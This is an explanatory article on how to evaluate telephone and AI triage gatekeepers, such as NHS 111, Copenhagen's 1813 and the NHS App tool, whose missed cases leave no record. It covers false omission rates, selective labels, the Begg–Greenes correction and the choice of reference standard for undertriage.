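# Evaluating AI gatekeepers whose mistakes are silent omissions

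## Automated gatekeepers and telephone triage

A gatekeeper is a person or system that decides which cases get human attention, and how soon. Examples include a receptionist who sorts requests for a doctor's appointment and software that passes some abuse reports to a moderator and closes the rest. To escalate a case is to pass it on for prompt human attention. When a gatekeeper escalates a case needlessly, the person who reviews it discovers the mistake. Failing to escalate a case that needed attention is called a silent omission, because usually nobody reviews the case and the gatekeeper's records show it as an ordinary closed one. Telephone triage services, which judge over the phone how urgently a caller needs care and from whom, have dealt with this problem for decades.

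Many medical programs only give advice. A program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray may mislead the radiologist, but the radiologist still sees the image and can disagree. A gatekeeper acts earlier, before it is settled whether a human will see the case at all. One product can do both jobs. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, the triage tool in the app of the National Health Service (NHS), England's public health system, either directs patients to a service or gives clinicians information for setting priorities. A ranking tool meant only to advise also becomes a gatekeeper once the queue is so long that staff reach the bottom of it too late.

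*The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that humans still review the final decisions of AI triage systems in the NHS, where fully automated routing is not widespread. How much protection this review gives depends on whether reviewers also open the low-ranked requests.

### One call, from first question to disposition

NHS 111 is England's telephone line for urgent problems that are not emergencies (those go to 999). The NHS tells patients that a health adviser will first ask who is calling, from where, why, and whether the call is about the caller or someone else. The adviser then follows NHS Pathways, software that contains linked sequences of questions. It dates from 2005, and all of NHS 111 and half of the English ambulance services now use it, according to NHS England's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device*.

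Suppose a man rings about stomach pain. NHS Pathways' *How it works* describes a first block of questions that checks for immediate threats by establishing whether he is conscious and breathing, and whether he is choking or having a fit. The block also has a fast route for callers who name a well-known condition, such as a heart attack or a stroke, because they are often right. A serious enough answer at this stage triggers an ambulance and ends the questions.

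If nothing of the kind turns up, the adviser uses a body map to pick the pathway for the man's main or worst symptom. If he cannot single one out, the adviser should ask a clinician. Each answer determines the next question. Dangerous possibilities come first, so a caller who is asked more questions generally has a milder problem. The sequence normally ends in a disposition, the outcome of a triage contact, which consists of a level of care and a time frame. Examples include an ambulance, a same-day appointment and advice on self-care. A further block of questions is open only to clinicians, who check earlier assessments and take over calls that have become too complex.

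The questions work from the man's symptoms and rule out dangers one by one, without diagnosing him. The opening block rules out only some of the life-threatening ones. Each reassuring answer moves a caller towards a less urgent disposition. One misunderstood question, or the wrong starting symptom on the body map, can lead to self-care advice for a seriously ill person, even if the adviser follows every rule.

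### Who answers in England, Denmark and the Netherlands

Countries differ in who asks the questions and how far that person may depart from the software. England and Scotland use call handlers without clinical training, while most other countries rely mainly on nurses, according to *Service use, clinical outcomes and user experience associated with urgent care services*, a review of 31 studies by Sexton, Dale and colleagues.

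NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026) reports 19.9 million calls to the English service in the year to March 2026. A clinician or clinical adviser assessed 45% of the triaged calls, and non-clinical advisers and the software decided the rest. Of the 17.6 million final dispositions, 12% were for an ambulance, 7% for a major emergency department, 43% for primary care (mostly general practitioners, or GPs) and 9% for self-care. According to the NHS, NHS 111 online applies the same algorithm without a call handler, using answers that users enter themselves. England therefore already has a fully automated gatekeeper, which runs on fixed rules.

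In the Copenhagen region, people call the 1813 hotline at any hour for injuries and outside GPs' working hours for illness. *Video triage in calls concerning children with fever* (Gren, Hasselager and colleagues, 2023) describes a service that covers 1.8 million people and takes over a million calls a year. Most of its call-handlers are registered nurses; physicians supervise and also answer calls. Call-handlers essentially either advise self-care, perhaps suggesting a visit to the GP on the next working day, or refer the caller to a hospital, which means an urgent care clinic for minor problems and an emergency department for more serious ones. Potentially life-threatening calls go to the ambulance service. Out-of-hours assessment at a Danish hospital requires a referral, so a decision to keep someone at home matters more than it would where patients can turn up without one.

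Nurses at 1813 must strictly follow its electronic decision tool unless a physician approves a deviation. Physicians may deviate without approval if they document it, according to *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*.

In Denmark's capital region, nearly 51,000 calls waited at least an hour for an answer from January to October 2026, up from just under 21,000 in 2024, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Næsten 80.000 opkald til akuttelefoner besvares først efter en time* (2026). A study of triage decisions will not include callers who give up in that queue and go without attention, because nobody made a triage decision about them. In England, callers abandoned about 614,000 calls in 2025/26.

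Dutch out-of-hours care runs through cooperatives of 50 to 200 GPs who work in rotating shifts, as *Performance of the Dutch Triage standard in managing fever in children* describes. Triage nurses answer the phone under a GP's supervision. They first check airway, breathing, circulation and disability (roughly, whether the patient is alert), then choose one of 56 main complaints and go through a few key questions. The software, called the Netherlands Triage Standard, turns the answers into an urgency level. *Call Characteristics of Patients Suspected of Transient Ischemic Attack (TIA) or Stroke* lists five:

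| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| U1 | ambulance within 15 minutes |
| U2 | GP consultation within 1 hour |
| U3 | GP consultation within 3 hours |
| U4 | GP consultation within 24 hours |
| U5 | telephone advice |

A nurse can overrule the level, mostly after consulting the GP. The reasons include instinct and a full schedule at the centre, so the same symptoms may get a different response on a busy night. As in Denmark, patients must contact the out-of-hours service before going to an emergency department, unless the situation looks life-threatening and someone calls an ambulance.

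### Rules, learned models and language models

NHS Pathways and the Dutch standard are rule-based. Experts wrote the questions and specified what follows from each answer, so the same answers always produce the same urgency level. After a bad outcome, an investigator can review the call to find the question where it went wrong. Experts can also build caution into the rules. Shaw and colleagues note that systems like NHS 111's may send people to a higher level of care as a precaution when information is limited. Overtriage means giving a case a higher urgency than it needed, and undertriage means giving it a lower one. Researchers disagree about how to establish what a case needed.

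In machine-learning triage, developers give a program past cases with known outcomes, and the program derives a rule by finding the combination of features that best predicts those outcomes. The rule usually gives each new case a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system escalates. *Development and internal validation of a diagnostic prediction model for life-threatening events* presents a statistical model of this general type for Dutch callers who are short of breath. *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* applied machine learning to recognising strokes among callers in Copenhagen.

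Inspecting such a model seldom reveals whether it is safe, so it has to be tested on cases that were not in its training data. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* describes a model that had an accuracy of 1.0 on its training cases but about 0.5 on others, because it had memorised patients instead of learning anything general about urgency.

A language model replies to the patient's own words, with no fixed list of questions or dispositions unless developers add them. It may give different advice for two descriptions of the same illness, or for the same description entered twice. Developers can make its answers to identical descriptions more consistent by changing how it picks its words, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a general-purpose model on written Japanese symptom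 descriptions. Even under settings that made its answers more reproducible, the model repeatedly failed to give urgent advice for red-flag symptoms, the warning signs of serious illness. Anyone who judged the replies by their fluency or general plausibility could easily have missed these failures.

According to Shaw and colleagues, AI triage systems commonly combine machine learning with rule-based clinical logic, and may use medical records and the current capacity of services as well as the patient's request. A system that considers capacity could treat the same request differently on a busy day, much as a Dutch nurse does, but there would be no nurse who remembered doing so.

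### The two-by-two table

Evaluators can describe any of these gatekeepers with the same four counts. For example, a hypothetical gatekeeper receives 100,000 requests a month, of which 1,000 need prompt attention. It escalates 40,000 requests, including 750 of those 1,000.

| | Needs prompt attention | Does not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 750 | 39,250 | 40,000 |
| Not escalated | 250 | 59,750 | 60,000 |
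| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The example assumes the right answer for each case, but to sort real cases into the two columns, evaluators need a reference standard. This is whatever they take as the right answer, which may be a panel's verdict, a protocol or a later outcome.

The proportions are plausible. Gren and colleagues cite findings that about 1% or less of acutely ill children in Belgian primary care and American emergency departments were seriously ill. They also cite a figure of 7% for serious infection among feverish children under five at an Australian children's emergency department, so the rate depends considerably on which children come. As for the share escalated, the 1813 helpline advised 56% of children to stay at home in 2018, which leaves 44% for referral.

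Three measures follow from the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of cases needing attention that the gatekeeper escalates: 750 / 1,000 = 75%.
- The false omission rate is the share of cases not escalated that did need attention: 250 / 60,000 = 0.42%.
- The negative predictive value is the share of cases not escalated that really did not need attention: 59,750 / 60,000 = 99.58%. It always equals 100% minus the false omission rate.

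A vendor could truthfully advertise that the gatekeeper is right about 99.58% of the 60,000 people it does not escalate, and a critic could truthfully reply that it misses one in four of the 1,000 people who need help. Both figures are calculated from the same 250 missed people.

The vendor's figure sounds impressive mainly because need is rare. A lottery that escalated 40,000 requests at random would, on average, catch 400 of the 1,000 and leave 600 among the other 60,000, for a negative predictive value of 99%. A perfect gatekeeper would score only one percentage point higher. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is an even worse guide, because the hypothetical gatekeeper gets 60.5% of its decisions right, while one that never escalated anybody would get 99% right.

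The dependence on rarity is easy to write down:

false omission rate = (1 − sensitivity) × share of requests in need ÷ share of requests not escalated

With the numbers above, the false omission rate is 0.25 × 0.01 ÷ 0.60, or 0.42%. If 10% of requests needed attention and the other terms stayed the same, the false omission rate would be 4.2% and the negative predictive value 95.8%. If only 0.1% did, the negative predictive value would be 99.96%. In all three cases, the gatekeeper would miss a quarter of the people in need. A service can therefore improve its negative predictive value just by attracting more callers with trivial complaints.

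Sensitivity also means little unless the share of cases escalated is reported with it, because a gatekeeper that escalates everything scores 100%. In the example, the gatekeeper makes about 52 needless escalations for every case it correctly escalates. Whether that is too many depends on how much staff time is available and how bad a miss would be.

Real services also have more than two dispositions, so evaluators have to decide which ones count as "escalated". *Call Characteristics of Patients Suspected of Transient Ischemic Attack (TIA) or Stroke* counts U1 and U2 as high urgency and everything from U3 down as low. Under that split, giving only telephone advice (U5) to a patient who needed a GP within three hours (U3) does not count as an error, because both levels are low urgency.

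Researchers who write their own test cases know in advance which ones are urgent. *Aspects of triage for infants* reports a test of this sort, in which staff used the Dutch standard on 40 fictional child patients. Sensitivity for high-urgency cases was 85%, and staff correctly rated 90% of the low-urgency cases as low. Those figures alone do not give a false omission rate for real calls, because the researchers chose how many of the 40 cases were urgent. With real requests, staff see the 40,000 escalated cases and can sort them into 750 urgent and 39,250 non-urgent ones. The other 250 urgent cases are among the 60,000 closed ones, and without knowing that number, nobody can calculate the sensitivity or the false omission rate.

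## Why missed cases leave no record

Some missed cases do leave a record. If a man with stomach pain gets self-care advice, calls back three hours later in worse pain and leaves in an ambulance, the service has records of both calls and can work out what went wrong if someone connects them. If he drives to a hospital instead, or dies at home, the service has only the record of a closed call that ended in self-care advice.

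### How a miss stays out of the records

Most obviously, nobody examines these cases. Staff have no reason to open the 60,000 requests that the hypothetical gatekeeper closes each month, because it is there to save them that work.

People the gatekeeper turns away also go elsewhere. A caller who distrusts NHS 111's advice can walk into an emergency department. If the caller has appendicitis, the hospital records it, perhaps without knowing about the call, and the diagnosis never reaches NHS 111. In Denmark and the Netherlands, where most patients have to phone first, more of the missed patients should come back through the same gatekeeper, which makes a miss somewhat easier to trace.

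Other misses are hard to trace because the diagnosis comes long after the decision. A child with meningitis gets worse within hours, and the parents remember the call. But someone whose cough turns out to be lung cancer may not be diagnosed until a year later, after contacting several services. By then it is hard to say which decision was wrong, or whether an earlier appointment would have changed the outcome.

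Staff may also stop looking for what the system does not flag. Automation researchers distinguish commission errors, in which people follow a machine's bad advice, from omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. After a year with a ranking tool, a receptionist who used to read every request in full may read only the top of the list carefully. Omission errors are a particular problem where a human nominally reviews everything, because the reviewer's approval makes a barely examined case look checked.

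The remaining sources are incident reports and complaints, which require someone to notice that something went wrong, connect it with the gatekeeper's decision and write it down. Patients are badly placed to do this because they seldom know what the right decision would have been. Even a written report may not reach the official statistics, because it must first pass a second screening. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes how hospital experts sort incident reports every day to decide which ones meet the legal criteria for official reporting, such as Minnesota's list of 29 reportable events.

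Han and colleagues tested 15 language models on this sorting job, using 5,074 cases that a language model wrote based on real incident reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted 95% of the cases correctly, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B sorted 52% correctly. Even a perfect sorter would not help with silent omissions, because it can only sort events that somebody has reported.

### Do few recorded failures show that a gatekeeper is safe?

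An operator who hardly ever hears of a missed case may reason like this:

1. The records contain few reports of missed cases.
2. If the gatekeeper missed many cases, the records would contain many reports of them.
3. Therefore the gatekeeper misses few cases.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the operator can confirm premise 1 by opening the files, but premise 2 is false. A missed case produces a report only if the patient comes to visible harm, someone connects the harm with the gatekeeper's decision, and that person reports it. Suppose, for illustration, that each step happens one time in five. Of the 250 people the hypothetical gatekeeper misses each month, 50 come to visible harm, someone makes the connection for 10, and 2 reports arrive.

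The operator sees only the 2 reports. One would expect 2 reports from 250 misses if one in 125 leads to a report, from 20 misses if one in 10 does, or from 2,000 misses if one in 1,000 does. The expected number of reports is the number of misses multiplied by the reporting rate, and the operator knows neither, so counting the reports more carefully won't reveal how many misses there were.

The trend in reports can mislead as well as the level. A doubling of misses should double the reports only if the share of misses that people report stays constant. That share may well change when software replaces a nurse, since patients may not know that a program made the decision and no nurse will remember the call. A service that receives 2 reports in an average month will also quite often receive 4 by chance, without any change in the gatekeeper.

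Premise 2 is closest to true for sudden, dramatic harm. If someone dies a few hours after getting self-care advice, the family will probably mention the call, and a coroner may ask for the recording. A long period without such reports is some evidence that these deaths are rare, but it is much weaker evidence about cancers found late or infections that a hospital treated successfully after a needless week of illness.

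Relying on the records can also make a gatekeeper worse. Suppose managers raise the threshold for escalation, so that the hypothetical gatekeeper escalates 20,000 requests a month and catches 600 of the 1,000 people in need. The change looks like a clear success in the monthly figures because needless escalations fall from 39,250 to 19,400 and the share of escalated requests that deserved attention rises from 1.9% to 3%. Misses rise from 250 to 400, but at one report per 125 misses, the expected number of reports only rises from 2 to about 3.

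### The NHS App triage tool

The tool that NHS England announced in July 2026 is a hard test because it has a published trial result, a promise of human review and an independent evaluation. According to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026), the tool asks patients about their health problem, adapts its follow-up questions to their answers, sometimes requests photos, and writes a summary that helps clinicians diagnose patients and set priorities. A Sussex practice with 23,000 patients tried it. NHS England reports that the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29% while patient satisfaction held steady. The tool is due to reach more than 200,000 patients (in London, according to HTN) within 12 months of the announcement, and all NHS App users by April 2028.

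Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* reports that NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool in the trial, whether demand merely moved from the phone to the app, or whether the practice's total workload fell.

Neither published result would change much if the tool missed patients. A patient who gets an answer in the app leaves the phone queue whether the answer is right or wrong. Some missed patients would ring the practice later, but even if all 250 people whom the hypothetical gatekeeper misses did so, they would add only 250 calls to a service that handles 100,000 requests, too few to notice beside a fall of 29%. Satisfaction is no better at revealing missed cases. A patient wrongly told that a pharmacy visit will do may be pleased with the quick reply, and one who has since become seriously ill is unlikely to fill in a survey.

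Human review could catch some of these misses. HTN reports that a clinician reviews the summary before the practice contacts the patient by phone or text message, and the NHS also promises clinical review in an account of plans for the app. If a clinician decides every request, the clinician is the gatekeeper, with the tool as an adviser. But under NHS England's looser description, the tool may also direct patients itself, including to self-care.

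A clinician reviewing the summary can also make an omission error. If the tool never asked about a stiff neck and the patient did not mention one, the summary will not contain it, and nothing prompts the clinician to ask. NHS England's announcement does not include how often clinicians at the Sussex practice changed the tool's suggested priority or asked patients for more information.

Shaw and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the research institute RAND Europe, are conducting the independent evaluation. It covers AI triage at patients' first contact with the NHS, including the plans for the app. Their protocol of May 2026 sets out a literature review, 25 to 30 interviews, visits to 6 to 8 members of practice staff at work, and a series of workshops. It does not include following patients to see what happened to them, and it states that the evaluation does not focus on metrics.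 During the visits, the researchers would avoid seeing identifiable medical records. The team lists as one of the project's risks that speed might prevent it from fully identifying the technology's downstream risks. It rates the impact as high and the likelihood as medium.

In July the team added a work package on evaluation and monitoring. Shaw and colleagues now plan to specify which indicators of safety and outcomes a service should collect, and which thresholds might trigger a review, a suspension or a return to the old system. They will base this on 20 to 25 publications, 10 to 12 further interviews and a workshop. A draft is due to the health department by the end of November 2026, and the final version by the end of December. This is a serious improvement on the May plan, but the team is designing measures for others to apply. The rollout is continuing in the meantime, and missed patients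 will show up in a published figure only if the framework includes a measure that can detect them and the NHS collects it.

The University of Oxford describes another study, an 18-month project at the same Sussex practice, that will examine whether AI triage shortens waits for same-day care, improves continuity of care and offers value for money. The system combines patients' answers with software that analyses their medical history. An industry partner hopes the work may eventually allow safe automation of some pathways, which would remove the clinician's review for those patients.

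The University of Manchester's *Improving the accuracy of artificial intelligence triage in primary care* is a four-year study of a different product, Patchs, which GP practices in England already use. The researchers state that nobody yet knows how accurate AI triage is or whether it treats all patients fairly.

In *Workforce and patient safety*, England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body had already recommended, more broadly, that NHS England evaluate the risks to patients of online consultation tools in general practice. NHS England replied that it had done considerable work to make such products safer.

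### Selective labels and verification bias

A gatekeeper's records have what statisticians call selective labels, meaning that the true outcome is known only for cases that an earlier decision let through. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) gives examples from courts, banks and employers. A court learns whether a defendant will reoffend on bail only if a judge grants bail, and a bank learns whether an applicant will repay only if it makes the loan. Similarly, a triage service learns whether a caller needed attention only if it escalates the call.

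In medical research, verification bias distorts estimates of a test's accuracy when doctors give the definitive examination to only some patients, typically those whose first test looked worrying.

Suppose an evaluator has only the hypothetical gatekeeper's records of escalated cases. They include 750 people who needed prompt attention, all of them escalated, so the gatekeeper's sensitivity appears to be 750 / 750 = 100%. Any gatekeeper, even one that chose cases by lottery, would get this score, because the calculation includes only escalated cases.

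To see what the records really imply, let M be the unknown number of missed people among the 60,000 closed requests:

sensitivity = 750 ÷ (750 + M)

M could be anything from 0 to 60,000, so the sensitivity lies between 1.2% (750 / 60,750) and 100%. Collecting more months of the same records would not narrow this range.

### The Begg–Greenes correction

An evaluator often knows the truth about a few of the closed cases. Suppose 2,400 of the 60,000 people happened to see a doctor soon afterwards, and the doctors found that 10 of them had needed prompt attention. Pooling all the checked cases would greatly overstate the sensitivity, because someone checked every escalated case but only one in 25 of the others. The pooled figure would be 750 / 760, or 98.7%.

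Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard remedy in 1983. It starts from Bayes' rule, which expresses sensitivity through quantities that are easier to observe:

sensitivity = P(need | escalated) × P(escalated) ÷ [P(need | escalated) × P(escalated) + P(need | not escalated) × P(not escalated)]

Here P(need | escalated) is the share of escalated cases that needed attention. It comes from the records and is 750 / 40,000, or 1.875%. The records also show that 40% of requests were escalated and 60% were not. The only unknown is the false omission rate, P(need | not escalated). The correction replaces it with the rate among the closed cases that someone checked, 10 / 2,400 or 0.417%. The first product is then 0.01875 × 0.40 = 0.0075 and the second is 0.00417 × 0.60 = 0.0025, so the sensitivity is 0.0075 / 0.0100, or 75%. This is equivalent to multiplying the 10 known misses by 25, for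 an estimated 250 people missed.

The corrected estimate is right in the example only because the checked cases were typical of all the closed ones. Suppose instead that they had twice the average risk, because people who felt worse were more likely to see a doctor. The true rate among the 60,000 is then half of 0.417%, and the gatekeeper missed 125 people. The correction still gives 250 missed people and a sensitivity of 75%, when the true sensitivity is 86%.

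The error can also go the other way. If the checked people had half the average risk, perhaps because the sickest had gone to a hospital that does not share its records, the gatekeeper missed 500 people and its sensitivity is 60%. The data on the 2,400 are the same in all three situations.

The evaluator can do better if the records contain the reason why some people were likelier to have a check. Suppose age explains all of the difference, and half the checks happened to fall on the small group of people over 75. The evaluator then applies the correction within each age group:

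| Age | Not escalated | Checked | Missed among those checked | Estimated total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 75 | 5,000 | 1,200 | 8 | 33 |
| 75 or under | 55,000 | 1,200 | 2 | 92 |
| All | 60,000 | 2,400 | 10 | 125 |

An estimate of missed cases is right if, among closed cases with the same recorded characteristics, people in need are no more likely to be checked than the others. A random sample meets this condition by design. Unplanned checks often fail it, because a doctor may call someone back after noticing a tone of voice that no database records.

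### Heart recordings from patients who had no test

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows that unrecorded reasons for testing can cause a machine-learning model to rank patients backwards, as well as distort estimates of accuracy. The study concerns acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. It includes heart attacks and unstable angina, in which the blood supply falls without damaging enough muscle to show up in a blood test. Confirming the state of the arteries requires an invasive procedure, cardiac catheterisation. In the study's emergency department data, 2,437 visits led to catheterisation within ten days, while 65,854 led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test.

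The researchers took three models that others had pre-trained on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They trained the models further on only the catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery. They then evaluated each model using AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the outcome a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

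Among catheterised patients, the models achieved a respectable AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, the same scores predicted major cardiovascular events in the following 30 days with an AUROC of only 0.381 to 0.478, so the patients the models rated as safer tended to have more events.

This happens because doctors usually catheterise a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Some forms of the disease show up clearly on an ECG, but others may not. Suppose 1,000 patients have normal ECGs, and 100 of them have a form of the disease that the ECG does not reveal. Doctors catheterise 90% of those 100, because of their other symptoms, and 5% of the remaining 900. The catheterised group then has 90 ill and 45 healthy patients, so two thirds are ill. Among the 865 patients who were not catheterised, 10 are ill, or about 1%.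 A model trained only on the ECGs of catheterised patients will associate a normal ECG with a high risk of disease, which is correct for those patients but dangerously wrong for everyone else.

To test this explanation, Schubert and colleagues trained further models, each on a different form of the illness, using patients in Chongqing, China, who had all had their coronary arteries imaged. They then applied these models to the untested emergency patients. Models for three types of heart attack kept an AUROC of 0.680 to 0.709, but the model for unstable angina, which can occur without ECG changes, had an AUROC of 0.310. Of the untested patients in that model's lowest-scoring tenth, 34.3% had a major event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% in the highest-scoring tenth, so a gatekeeper that relied on this model would escalate the patients at lower risk.

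One weakness is that the researchers could not use the same outcome for both groups, since untested patients do not get stents. Major events also have causes other than a missed coronary syndrome. But the heart attack models predicted the same events well in the same untested patients, so the change of outcome cannot explain the whole reversal. In a simulation where the researchers knew every true outcome, even a model that estimated the risk of tested patients perfectly fell to 0.38 among the untested.

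The simulation also tried giving tested patients more weight the more they resembled untested ones, a remedy related to the Begg–Greenes correction. Weights based on the ECG alone did not prevent the reversal. Weights based on the true probability of testing, including the information hidden from the model, restored a useful ranking, but evaluators seldom know that probability outside a simulation. In the hospital data, the researchers could see the failure only because the dataset recorded later events for untested patients. Major events followed 8,362 visits by these patients, compared with 1,210 visits by catheterised patients.

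### Comparing decision-makers

Differences between decision-makers can supply some of the missing information. Chen and colleagues build on studies of bail, in which defendants are assigned to judges more or less at random and some judges release more people than others. A lenient judge might release the kind of defendant a strict judge would detain, so the lenient judge's records contain outcomes that the strict judge's records lack.

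Telephone triage has a similar structure if each call goes to whichever nurse is free. Suppose the hypothetical gatekeeper is a team of nurses, and a more cautious team handles another 100,000 comparable requests, escalates 60,000 and finds 900 people in need. Because the callers are comparable, at least about 900 of the first team's callers must also have been in need. The first team found 750, so we can tell without reopening any closed cases that it missed at least about 150 and that its sensitivity is at most about 750 / 900, or 83%.

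The lower limit barely improves. The cautious team left 40,000 requests unexamined, so as many as 40,900 of its callers could have been in need, and the first team's sensitivity could be as low as 1.8%.

An exact answer requires a stronger assumption, that the extra cases escalated by the cautious team are as likely to need attention as the average caller. That team escalated 20,000 more requests and found 150 more people in need, a rate of 0.75%. If the same rate applied to all 100,000 callers, 750 people would be in need, but the cautious team has already found 900, so the assumption must be wrong here. Competent nurses escalate the most worrying callers first, so the additional ones are less likely to need help. Comparing only callers with similar recorded symptoms would make the assumption more plausible, but Chen and colleagues consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong,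 and they derive the tightest possible bounds for when these conditions fail.

Some earlier researchers filled in the missing outcomes by assuming a negative outcome whenever several decision-makers consistently reject the same kind of case. In triage, this would mean recording a caller as healthy because every nurse would have given self-care advice. If all the nurses overlook the same unusual sign of a heart attack, the method counts their shared mistake as a correct decision.

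Comparing lenient and strict gatekeepers is harder when one program makes all the decisions. A national tool that applies the same rule everywhere allows no such comparison unless its operator varies the threshold between comparable groups of patients.

### Reporting a range

An evaluator who does not trust any of these assumptions can report the range of possible answers and show how each assumption narrows it. For the hypothetical gatekeeper, the initial range is 1.2% to 100%. If the evaluator does not generalize from the 2,400 checked cases to other people, those cases narrow the range only to 1.3% to 98.7%.

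A modest assumption limits the number of possible misses much further. Suppose the closed requests need attention no more often than the escalated ones, meaning the gatekeeper does no worse than random selection. Then at most 1.875% of the 60,000 closed cases, or 1,125 people, are misses, and the sensitivity is at least 40%. After the ECG study, readers might want some evidence for this assumption even when the gatekeeper performs well on the cases it escalates.

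Even a wide range of possible error rates can be enough to justify replacing an algorithm. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study algorithms that policymakers judge by their accuracy for each of two groups of people and by how equally they treat the groups. They make no assumption about why some outcomes are missing. For certain common measures of accuracy and fairness, they show how to test whether any possible values of the missing outcomes would place the current algorithm among the best available. If none would, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing values are.

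The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Liu and colleagues also point out that a developer who calculates accuracy only from observed outcomes may overstate it, and that the resulting documents may leave out the cases that matter most to a regulator.

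## What counts as undertriage

Researchers who use different reference standards can find very different numbers of misses in the same calls.

*Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*, a 2017 study by Hejdi Gamst-Jensen and colleagues, describes a call to Copenhagen's 1813 hotline. An elderly woman had severe abdominal pain, which she compared to kidney stones, and her breathing was audibly affected. The call-handler said it was probably just a stomach infection and told her to take two paracetamol and go to bed. She later rang for an ambulance, and the emergency service classed the problem as chest pain.

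An evaluator could decide whether the first call was undertriage by checking whether the call-handler followed the protocol, entering the symptoms into a different triage tool, asking experienced doctors for their opinion of the recording, or looking up what the hospital found. These checks can easily give different answers.

### Protocols, other tools and nurses' ratings

Comparing decisions with a protocol is easy and repeatable, but it shows only whether a call-handler or program followed the rules. Heart attacks sometimes cause abdominal pain. If the protocol for abdominal pain has no question that would detect them, a call-handler who follows it perfectly and tells a patient having a heart attack to go to bed has made no mistake by this standard.

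*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that depends heavily on this kind of comparison. A language model reads a nurse's notes on a call, picks one of 314 commercial telephone triage guidelines and answers its questions. A fixed rule then sets the disposition from the most urgent question answered "yes". The guidelines' publisher wrote the 566 test scenarios, each built around a single guideline question. The system chose the guideline's disposition in 95% of them, compared with 47% for the same language model without the guidelines.

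The researchers acknowledge that this is circular. Accuracy fell to 41% and 58% on the suitable cases from two sets of vignettes (short written cases) by other researchers. Clinical experts considered those vignettes too short on detail to settle without a follow-up question, which the system could not ask. That is a fair explanation for the lower accuracy, but real callers also leave things out, and the system treats any symptom missing from the notes as absent. The 95% is good evidence that software can carry out these guidelines when the notes are complete, but weak evidence about how many sick callers it would miss.

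Using another triage tool as the standard has a similar weakness. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared NHS 111's online symptom checker with ChatGPT and Gemini on written cases. One case was acute angle-closure glaucoma, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness. Both chatbots recommended an emergency department, while the NHS tool recommended a call with a nurse. The researchers had set the right answers in advance, so they recorded undertriage by the NHS tool. If they had used the NHS tool as the standard, they would have recorded overtriage by both chatbots. They would also have missed any mistakes the chatbots shared with the NHS tool.

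Many AI studies judge a model against the urgency levels nurses recorded, often on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) acknowledges that these levels are not a perfect gold standard and aims only to reproduce routine decisions. A model that matched every nurse's decision, including the mistakes, would get a perfect score.

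The nurse may also have known more than the tool. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) tested two triage tools on text from hospital records. They compared the tools' triage levels with those set by nurses who had seen the patients and their vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure. A tool that gives a less urgent level than the nurse may have reasoned well from too little information. That matters to a developer looking for the fault, but the patient waits too long either way.

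### A panel that listens to the call

Doctors who listen to a recording can notice things that no protocol covers, such as laboured breathing or a caller who plays down the pain. But they can only judge what is on the recording, so they may approve wrong advice if nobody mentioned the crucial symptom.

Reviewers' verdicts also depend on what they know about later events. Huibers, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care*, warn of hindsight bias in expert reviews, because even a contact that seemed highly urgent often looks less urgent afterwards. A reviewer who knows that a patient's chest pain was heartburn may approve self-care advice that was reckless when the nurse gave it. Hindsight can also make a reasonable decision look negligent if the patient died. Researchers can prevent much of this bias by withholding the outcome from the panel, but then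 nobody learns whether the panel's judgement was right.

### What later happened to the patient

Heerschap and colleagues decided against using hospital admissions and deaths as a reference standard, although these seem more objective than opinions. A patient with chest pain may rightly get top priority, receive quick treatment and go home without needing intensive care. The triage would look excessive if judged by that outcome. Whether a patient is in hospital the next day also depends on other illnesses and on how readily the local hospital admits people.

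The advice can also change the outcome that evaluators use to judge it. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviews an American study that compared a COVID-19 self-triage tool's advice with emergency department visits in the next 48 hours. The tool had recommended emergency care to 14 of the 16 patients who went. But if the tool told a seriously ill person to stay at home and they did, the advice would count as correct because they made no visit.

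Some patients get worse only after a reasonable decision. In Rørtveit, Meland and Hunskaar (2013), *Changes of triage by GPs during the course of prehospital emergency situations*, GPs on a Norwegian island rated the urgency of 240 emergency patients when the call came in and again after examining them. They raised the urgency for 26 patients. In 13 of these cases the GPs could not have known without an examination, in 7 accurate information was missing at the time of the call, and in 6 the patient had deteriorated since the call.

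On these figures, someone who counts every upgrade as a telephone error would blame the GPs for 26 cases, when better questioning on the phone could have prevented perhaps 7. The numbers are small, and the GPs gave both ratings after the event, so they may have adjusted the first to fit the second. The 13 are also not all excusable, because a cautious gatekeeper should arrange an examination if nothing else can settle how urgent a case is.

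### Two figures for the 1813 hotline

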